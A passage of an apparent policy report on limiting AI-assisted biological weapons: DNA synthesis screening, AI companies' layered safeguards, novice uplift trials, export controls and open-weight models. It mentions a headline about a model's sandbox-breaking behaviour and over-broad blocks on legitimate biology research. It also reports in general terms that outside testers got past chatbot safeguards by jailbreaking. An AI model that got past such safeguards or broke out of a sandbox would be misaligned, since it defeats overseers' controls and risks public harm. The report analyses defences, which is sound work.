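| Suppliers that screen | Careless buyer stopped at the first order | Determined buyer succeeds within five orders, refusals have no consequences | Determined buyer succeeds within five orders, half of refusals end the attempt |
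|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 45% | 98% | 71% |
| 80% | 72% | 81% | 43% |
| 95% | 86% | 54% | 25% |

Reporting is therefore about as important as refusal. At 80 percent coverage, it cuts the determined buyer's chances almost in half, even if no more companies screen. Reports would be less effective against a buyer with a convincing false identity, and a supplier cannot easily see what a customer has ordered elsewhere. Several groups have begun work on a shared system for spotting suspicious patterns across companies.

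The table also assumes that the buyer cannot tell which suppliers screen. A buyer who knows of one supplier that doesn't screen needs only a single order, however many others do. IFP therefore wants governments to keep buyers uncertain about which suppliers screen. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars did. The comparison is imperfect, since a careful supplier has good commercial reasons to advertise its screening. The new American policy also makes secrecy harder, because scientists with federal funding have to be able to find out which suppliers the government has certified. That gives other people a good idea of which suppliers are not certified. A law that covered every supplier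 in a country would avoid this problem.

Sentinel Bio modelled the same question with the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande. In their model, screening achieves very little when few suppliers take part and improves rapidly once more than 50 to 60 percent do. They chose 80 percent participation as the target for 2030. The finding that screening works better with wider participation is convincing, but the numbers depend on guesses about how attackers behave, and nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon.

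It also matters whether coverage is measured by the share of companies that screen or by their share of sales. If a few big companies that screen receive most of the orders, a careless buyer will probably choose one of them. A determined buyer can look for a small company that doesn't screen, so for that buyer the share of companies matters more. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, though some of the others may screen without announcing it.

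### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. It saves scientists days of waiting for a delivery, but no supplier sees what they make. In the example above, a machine without built-in checks would be equivalent to a supplier that never screens orders, and its owner could use it repeatedly without leaving a record with another company. The only outside check may be the one the manufacturer makes when it sells the machine.

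The November policy requires new synthesizers sold to federally funded scientists to refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, and it lets them work offline only under conditions that NIST has approved. The 2024 framework had covered the sale of these machines and asked manufacturers to add screening, but it was less strict. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free automated screening system that works with benchtop machines and keeps customers' sequences private, which addresses a common worry among companies with trade secrets.

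Machines already in laboratories are a harder problem. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy does not cover them. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to exchange them or buy them back. Governments still have time to act because few machines are in use and today's models are less capable than the big suppliers. They should act now, since building a check into a new product is much easier than adding one to thousands of old ones. Monrad and colleagues could not find anyone who works full-time on securing these machines.

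### Cost and competition

Suppliers complain mainly that screening costs money and that a company that screens can lose business to one that doesn't. A wrongly flagged order may also drive away a good customer. The benefit goes to the public, so a supplier that spends more on screening gets little in return.

Checking sequences now costs little because good software is free. Checking customers is more expensive because employees have to look up institutions and publications. IFP cites a study in which a human review cost $14.04 per customer, while a review with AI help cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the human review would add between 7 and 20 percent to the cost of a customer's first order, and the AI-assisted review less than 2 percent. The cost would fall further if scientists could prove their identity once and use the same credential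 with every supplier. This is a good example of channelling, because AI makes it cheaper to restrict the misuse of AI.

A legal requirement answers the complaint about competition better than cheaper software does, because every company has to bear the cost. Many suppliers want one for this reason. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers joined Nobel laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in signing an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies' support is welcome but costs them little, because the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes.

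AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* goes further and argues that a mandate would give companies that meet American standards an advantage over those that do not. But Mehta and Hopkins warn of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves and smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Free software and clear public standards would reduce this risk. An exporter could still lose foreign customers to a competitor in a country without screening rules, and only wider adoption abroad would solve that.

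The costs to society look modest compared with the possible benefits. British and European researchers estimated that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, mainly by preventing pandemics. That estimate depends heavily on how likely a deliberate pandemic is, which nobody knows. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the American policy to create a great deal of work for universities' biosafety officers, which the suppliers' costs do not include.

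### Compared with uranium and chemical precursors

Unlike most restrictions on AI itself, DNA screening still works after the models have spread. Someone who has downloaded a model, removed its safeguards and retrained it on forbidden data still needs the DNA. For the same reason, control of fissile material remains effective when bomb designs leak. IFP makes this comparison, noting that nobody thinks private citizens should be able to order plutonium to their homes.

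The comparison with plutonium is fair in principle, but DNA is much harder to control. Few people have a peaceful reason to own plutonium, whereas synthetic DNA is cheap and laboratories everywhere order it daily. Anyone with basic laboratory equipment can also copy a tiny amount of DNA many times.

Chemical precursors are a closer match to synthetic DNA, since they too have many legitimate buyers and suppliers. A large order for a precursor can reveal a chemical weapons programme, but the substance is the same whether the buyer wants to make ink or mustard gas. With DNA, the supplier can read the sequence and often tell what it is for, so screening is better at spotting a dangerous order of DNA than of an ordinary precursor. That advantage depends on software recognising what a sequence does, and AI is making this harder, though it can't disguise plutonium in the same way.

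People can also avoid DNA synthesis altogether. Gronvall notes that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch, and the Sentinel Bio staff consider controls on collections of live pathogens comparably important. A state with its own laboratories can make its own DNA, so screening would do little to slow a government programme. Screening mainly restricts individuals and small groups, who are also the most likely to gain from AI's help.

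Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months or years of delay screening would cause. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* suggests that screening may prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents "for many years", but that advances in protein design will gradually weaken it. Monrad and colleagues accept that this may happen and are prepared to give screening a lower priority if it does. Sentinel Bio has already started a second programme, which will begin with contract research companies, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

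## AI companies' limits on help with biological and chemical weapons

An AI company can act against a weapons project earlier than a DNA supplier, which sees the project only when somebody places an order. The company's most capable models usually run on computers it controls, so it can act while someone is still asking questions. Its limits are aimed mainly at individuals and small groups without a state's laboratories, whom DNA screening also restricts.

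### How the layers work

No single safeguard is reliable, so the leading companies use several. They begin by testing a model before release. Anthropic measures its models against two capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy a known kind of chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Many of the tests use a version of the model that will answer harmful questions, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

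The company also trains the model to refuse. Training works well on a plain request for a weapon, but users can sometimes get round it by disguising what they want, which is known as jailbreaking. Companies add classifiers, like the nuclear one that Anthropic built with NNSA, because a jailbreak that works on the model may not work on the classifier. Classifiers can scan messages and answers as they appear and stop the conversation.

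Some misuse is visible only over time, as when one account asks fifty questions that look harmless individually but together form a plan. Staff and slower programs review conversations afterwards for such patterns, and the company can close the account and fix the gap in its safeguards. Finally, managed access lets vetted scientists use a version of the model with fewer blocks. All of these layers depend on the model's weights staying on the company's computers, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any of the checks that are separate from it.

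### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic first used its stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model needed them, but its policy required them unless it could show that a model was well below the threshold, and rising test scores meant it could no longer do so. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under the older, weaker standard.

The stricter standard, AI Safety Level 3, is meant only to stop a model from helping with long, multi-step weapons work beyond what people could do without a language model. It is not meant to hide single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards reliably enough to extract a long series of useful answers. This priority is sensible because a person making a weapon needs correct help at many stages, and one leaked answer is rarely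 enough.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect its model weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. The weights are so large that copying them out at that speed would take a long time and show up as unusual traffic. Anthropic designed these controls mainly to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, so it is unclear how well they would work against an intelligence agency.

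Anthropic said in 2025 that it might relax the safeguards if further tests cleared the model, but it has since tightened them for its strongest models. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has the stricter safeguards, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos. When Fable's classifiers catch a risky biology request, an older model answers instead. In the current version, Fable 5.2, that model is Claude Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This is gentler than a refusal, but Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities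 too, so Opus 5 needs safeguards of its own.

### OpenAI, Google and Moonshot

OpenAI and Google also increased their precautions in 2025, for much the same reason as Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. OpenAI first applied the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework to biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, also as a precaution. In ChatGPT agent, a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower model then judged whether the answer was safe to show.

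OpenAI's framework compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's 2025 standard compared it with what people could do without language models. Either baseline keeps the threshold from rising as chatbots improve. If a company instead compared each new model with its rivals' latest ones, it could conclude every time that the model added very little, even as the total help available grew.

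Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets early-warning levels below its "critical capability levels." Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the early-warning level for biological and chemical weapons in August 2025, and Google added safeguards without concluding that the model had reached the critical level. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* recommends similar warning levels for the whole industry. It points out that Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Mythos 5 although the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, so companies already make important decisions about models that fall between thresholds. Stating the intermediate levels in advance would make those decisions easier to check.

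OpenAI has a managed-access programme called Rosalind Biodefense, and Google DeepMind is also looking to give trusted users access to Gemini through Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab has £100 million of government money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

Much less is public about how Chinese developers test for these risks. One of the few tests of a leading Chinese model with human participants comes from another developer's report, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares a new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, using only the model they were assigned. Beam's group did worse than Kimi's, but the groups were small and one outlying score affected the comparison. The report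 concludes that neither model materially helps novices. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because measuring how much a model helps requires a group that works without either model.

Moonshot has also published the weights of earlier Kimi models, which puts those copies beyond the reach of any classifier or account monitor.

### Trials with novices

Most of the evidence on uplift comes from trials that compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. The largest laboratory trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. About half, chosen at random, had access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that resemble the steps for making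 a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 using the internet without them. The models helped more with growing cells than with the core tasks. Among everyone who started, 69 percent of the model group and 55 percent of the internet group succeeded in growing cells, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 percent, a statistically significant difference. The model group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

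Hong and colleagues later combined the tasks and estimated that using a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (the model makes success less likely) to 2.62. The trial was too small for its purpose. The researchers had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. That is a fair reading, though the result doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

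Work on a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

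The blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports that accuracy rose from about 5 percent without a model to 17 percent with one, so the assisted novices still got most answers wrong. The ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without a model instead of being assigned at random. But the gap is too wide for these weaknesses alone to explain, and it suggests that models in 2025 already gave novices substantial help with written problems.

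In a third kind of trial, people write an attack plan, which experts then grade. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind at Amazon with 527 non-experts, divided among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some people planned without the model, some with it, and others planned without it on the first day and used it to revise their plan on the second. The graders did not know which plans had involved a model.

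Gupta and colleagues called uplift material only if it was a statistically significant improvement of at least 10 percent of the scale, both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this test. The biological plans showed the least uplift. Technical and operational experts separately estimated how likely these plans were to lead to the release of an agent, and the lowest of their average estimates was 7 percent. When people revised the chemical plans, the practical arrangements improved but the science did not.

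Before releasing the model, Amazon retrained it and updated its filters, and in a second round of tests the model no longer exceeded the radiological threshold. But a model fails only if new and revised plans both improve, so it could help with one kind and still pass.

| Trial | People | Work | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks in a laboratory | Mostly from the first half of 2025, with GPT-5 added partway through | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
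| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | From the first half of 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Attack plans | One unnamed model before release | Material uplift in radiological plans only |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small group of novices | A five-hour laboratory plan | Beam before its launch, and Kimi K3 | No material help from either, but no internet-only comparison |

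Most of the models in the laboratory trial were about a year and a half old by December 2026. People in policy debates often cite the trial alongside the abilities of current models, which are from a later generation. No laboratory trial of comparable size has tested the models of late 2026.

### High scores and modest laboratory results

The models were already scoring impressively on tests by themselves before results from any of these trials came out. The best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Experts averaged 22 percent on the parts they took, and by early 2026 the newest models scored 55 to 61 percent by themselves, the Hindustan Times reports. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 already outperformed 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation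 that evaluates AI models.

These scores are consistent with the laboratory trial, because a project can fail at steps that a written test leaves out. Suppose a novice has a 50 percent chance of making a sound plan and a 10 percent chance of carrying it out, which gives a 5 percent chance of success. A model that raises the first figure to 95 percent would do very well on a test of planning, but the novice's overall chance of success would rise only to 9.5 percent. In a group of 77, about seven people would succeed instead of four, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

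Tacit knowledge is the usual explanation for why a plan is hard to carry out. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of pipetting (moving tiny amounts of liquid), which students may attempt more than 50 times before they get it right. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show how a technique should look.

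Tacit knowledge doesn't explain all the results. Models helped most with growing cells, which depends heavily on sterile technique and a trained eye. They helped least with assembling DNA, where participants mainly needed correct information about sequences and materials, and the models often got it wrong. Homeland Security Newswire reports that SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' conversations and found frequent incorrect advice. An expert would have noticed many of these errors, but the novices often could not. The novices also used the models poorly. Two-fifths of them never uploaded a picture of their work, and in Zhang and colleagues' study the models often did better alone than with a novice's help.

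A repeat of the laboratory trial with current models would probably find more uplift, though nobody can say how much. Better software would change little if hand skills were the only obstacle, but wrong advice about DNA was another, and models now give better advice about it. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, reports that models already match or exceed experts on some tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, lists designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory robots among them.

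The same review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 support this. Specialists tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with a version that had no safeguards and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. The model gave over-optimistic plans and sometimes guessed at figures, and people who knew the subject were more likely to notice these flaws. Anthropic's own science fellows, who were not weapons specialists, produced plans that graders rated only marginally feasible.

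Thresholds based on help to complete novices may not cover the people who gain most. The mid-level scientists whom Bajema and Zarka described can already do the laboratory work, so a model that fills gaps in their knowledge could help them more than full instructions would help a beginner.

### How often the safeguards fail

Outsiders have repeatedly obtained answers that the safeguards should have stopped. In April 2026, biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies told *The New York Times* that several chatbots had explained how to obtain genetic material, alter pathogens and release them, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). David Relman of Stanford said that one chatbot gave him steps he had not asked about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable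 real-world harm.

Both sides may be right about a particular answer. Much of the information is public, and an attacker would still need considerable skill. But a model can collect scattered facts, put them in order and fit them to one person's situation, which makes them more useful. The companies' reply would be more convincing if they let independent specialists compare their models' answers with what a novice could find in a library.

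In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 percent of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Most of them used models released before the stricter safeguards of mid-2025, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. That is real progress, but a universal jailbreak is a method that works across many questions, and testers could still have obtained single answers without one. Other companies' chatbots may also be easier to get past.

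No one has published an estimate of how much delay these limits cause. A novice who gets a refusal from one chatbot can try another in minutes, so the delay depends on the least restricted capable model they can reach. Someone who needs the best models faces a longer wait, perhaps until a less restricted developer catches up. A company's safeguards may also expose an attempt they don't stop, if staff notice the account and tell the police.

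### Honest researchers

As with nuclear questions, most of the people the classifiers stop are honest users such as students, doctors and scientists. The pharmaphorum article *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes an immediate backlash from researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would pass questions on biology and chemistry to an older model. People asking about laboratory results or symptoms ran into the same safeguard.

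Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that after the company changed the classifiers in August, biology-related switches to the older model fell by about 85 percent in its tests. Help Net Security reports that biology blocks fell by about a further 40 percent between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. If the two measurements were comparable, about 9 percent of the original interruptions would remain (0.15 × 0.6).

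That improvement shows how broad the first version's blocks were, but the percentages only compare the two versions, so readers cannot tell from them how many legitimate requests still fail. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. Fewer blocks could also mean that the safeguards miss dangerous requests more often. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but outsiders would need data on missed dangerous requests as well as false alarms to judge this.

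The companies' main reply is that serious researchers can apply for managed access. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. In September it was open to American organisations by invitation, according to R&D World, and by November organisations could apply. Managed access helps a large American institute much more than a student, a small company or a public health laboratory in a poorer country. People who have done nothing wrong also have to wait for approval.

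Some of that burden is probably justified for the narrow set of questions that would help most with a weapon, but it is much harder to justify for ordinary research. Extending the single credential proposed for DNA orders, so that scientists could also use it with AI companies, would be less burdensome. Scientists would also be less tempted to use a less restricted model, where no one could monitor their questions.

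### Who can compel the companies

Anthropic's thresholds and safeguards began as voluntary promises, and the company has often rewritten them. Its policy dates from September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.0 turned some earlier commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic would only partly follow on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the chemical and biological safeguards remained a promise that holds regardless of what competitors do. They are therefore among the firmest parts of the policy, though Anthropic could still amend them.

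The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, whose signatories must always assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

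California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help to create or release a biological or chemical weapon. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will impose similar duties from January 2027. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework that covers California's law and the European code.

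These laws make it harder for a company to ignore its promises, but they let the company decide most of what it promises. California does not set a score at which a model is too dangerous or require developers to use classifiers, so a developer could comply by following a weak plan. European officials have more room to object that a company's measures are inadequate.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, contains only voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps are not specific to chemical or biological weapons, but they could still help if the standards require auditors to examine the weapons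 safeguards. An auditor with access to cases those safeguards missed could answer questions that the companies' published percentages leave open.

### Companies as their own judges

Critics object that a company that profits from releasing a model also decides whether the model is safe to release. The blog post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* made this objection in May 2025, noting that such plans were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules on frontier models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed CB-2, but complains that the company never states what test result would have changed its mind.

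The results he quotes make the complaint easy to understand. In design exercises with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still showed poor judgement about which ideas were new. The threshold's definition gives no way to weigh the longer time estimate against the low feasibility scores.

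Anthropic can reply that it has mostly erred on the side of caution. It applied the 2025 safeguards before it was sure they were needed, and it restricted Mythos 5 without finding that the model had crossed the CB-2 threshold. It also uses outside testers. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

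This answers the charge of bad faith better than the charge of vagueness. Caution was also easier when it annoyed only a few biologists than it might be if a rival were about to release a stronger model. Amazon's trial shows that a developer can set a numerical trigger before it sees the results, even if 10 percent of a grading scale is a somewhat arbitrary choice. A single number might miss a danger that nobody had thought to measure, so experts would still need the power to restrict a model that passed. But a stated trigger would let outsiders see when a company had changed its standard, and EU or California regulators could hold the company to the standard it published.

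## Export controls and models anyone can download

A company can enforce its safeguards only on people who use the model through its computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the safeguards, and no regulator can recall the copy. The United States has therefore tried to control exports of capable models, and of the chips that train and run them, under the law that already covers goods such as machine tools and chemicals.

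### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. BIS justified the rule partly by the risk of weapons of mass destruction. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites an intelligence assessment that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop such weapons. It gives the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that provides a beginner with protocols and troubleshooting help.

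The rule required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips almost anywhere. Eighteen close allies could get them fairly freely, countries under an American arms embargo (including China) could expect a refusal, and most other countries faced limits on how many they could buy.

The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would require a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The control extended to some closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology.

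The American export control exempted open-weight models. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that it also exempted any closed model that took less computing to train than the most advanced open-weight one. If a developer published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with fewer would no longer need a licence. This was logical, since there is little point in stopping the export of a model when anyone can download a better one. But it meant that a single developer in any country could loosen the control by publishing a large enough model.

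The threshold would also have missed many models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, which is below the limit, though this figure is speculative. It estimates that DeepSeek used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ for its open-weight V3.2, a twenty-fourth of the limit. Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with less computing. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored 126 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of a model that took less than a quarter as many operations and scored 141.

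The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. Officials said the rule would hold back American innovation, burden companies with paperwork and offend dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had made similar complaints. These objections were mostly about selling chips, and nobody in the administration argued that the concern about weapons was mistaken.

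Guidance BIS issued at the same time still reflected some of that concern. If a data centre trains AI models for Chinese firms, companies that supply it with chips should treat that as a warning sign of a prohibited weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS formally deleted the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including the control on weights, which it had never enforced.

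### Chips and rented computing

BIS introduced controls on selling advanced chips to China in October 2022, before the Diffusion Rule, and tightened them a year later. They remained in place after the rule ended. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for choosing chips as a control point, which also make chips more like uranium than software: large training runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, suppliers can refuse to sell to a buyer, and officials can count operations.

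Unlike uranium, chips can be used by customers in another country without being shipped there. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, and Chinese companies rented time on them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had long advised that providing computing power over the internet was not an export.

It reversed that position in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company headquartered in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country access to more than a set amount of computing. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to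 US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by spreading its work across them.

The rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train or supply a model for such a company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the recipient is an American company that files monthly reports.

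AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule, which suggests the rule is having an effect. The firm also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. That would be around a million H100s if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts with its cooling. These are one firm's figures, but even a tenth as many chips would mean the older controls leaked badly.

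The new rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised to protect Chinese interests, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

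The limit is set for companies that train frontier models, and a weapons project needs much less computing power. 750 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day. Without a licence, a company could use them to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3.2 in a little over five months, or one as large as the biggest biological models in under six weeks. Adapting an existing model takes far less computing power. The retraining that restored a protein model's missing knowledge of viruses cost less than $80.

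Chip controls can still slow weapons-related uses indirectly. The most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies. With less computing power, those companies may take longer to match the best American models and release the results for anyone to download. How much longer is unclear, because they have also learned to use their chips very efficiently.

Exporters cannot see what a buyer does with a chip after delivery, so they rely on records and customers' answers. Chips that measured and reported their own use would help. Ansari cites estimates that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then chip-making may be less concentrated, and buyers may be able to get chips without this feature from other suppliers.

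### The order against Claude

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from other users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as the first time the department had treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology.

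The government was worried about hacking rather than weapons of mass destruction. Someone had reportedly found a way past Fable's safeguards. The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* reports Anthropic's reply that the method exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if its claim was right, the order did not delay anyone willing to switch to another company's product.

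The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on future releases (Reuters, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, The Straits Times). So the order helped somewhat in winning these promises. But it also cut off hospitals, companies and researchers along with any spies, which is a serious drawback in a control that a government may have to use in a hurry.

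That August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. It reportedly covers only the hacking abilities of closed models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two likely reasons for leaving out open models. Anyone can strip their safeguards after the review, and the administration wants American companies to publish more of them to compete with Chinese ones. The risk that safeguards will be stripped is a reason to review an open model more carefully before release, since nobody can fix it afterwards.

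### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, which limits how long companies' safeguards can delay misuse. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2, a model that the Beijing company Z.ai published in June 2026. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several other estimates, and the blog post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests.

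| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
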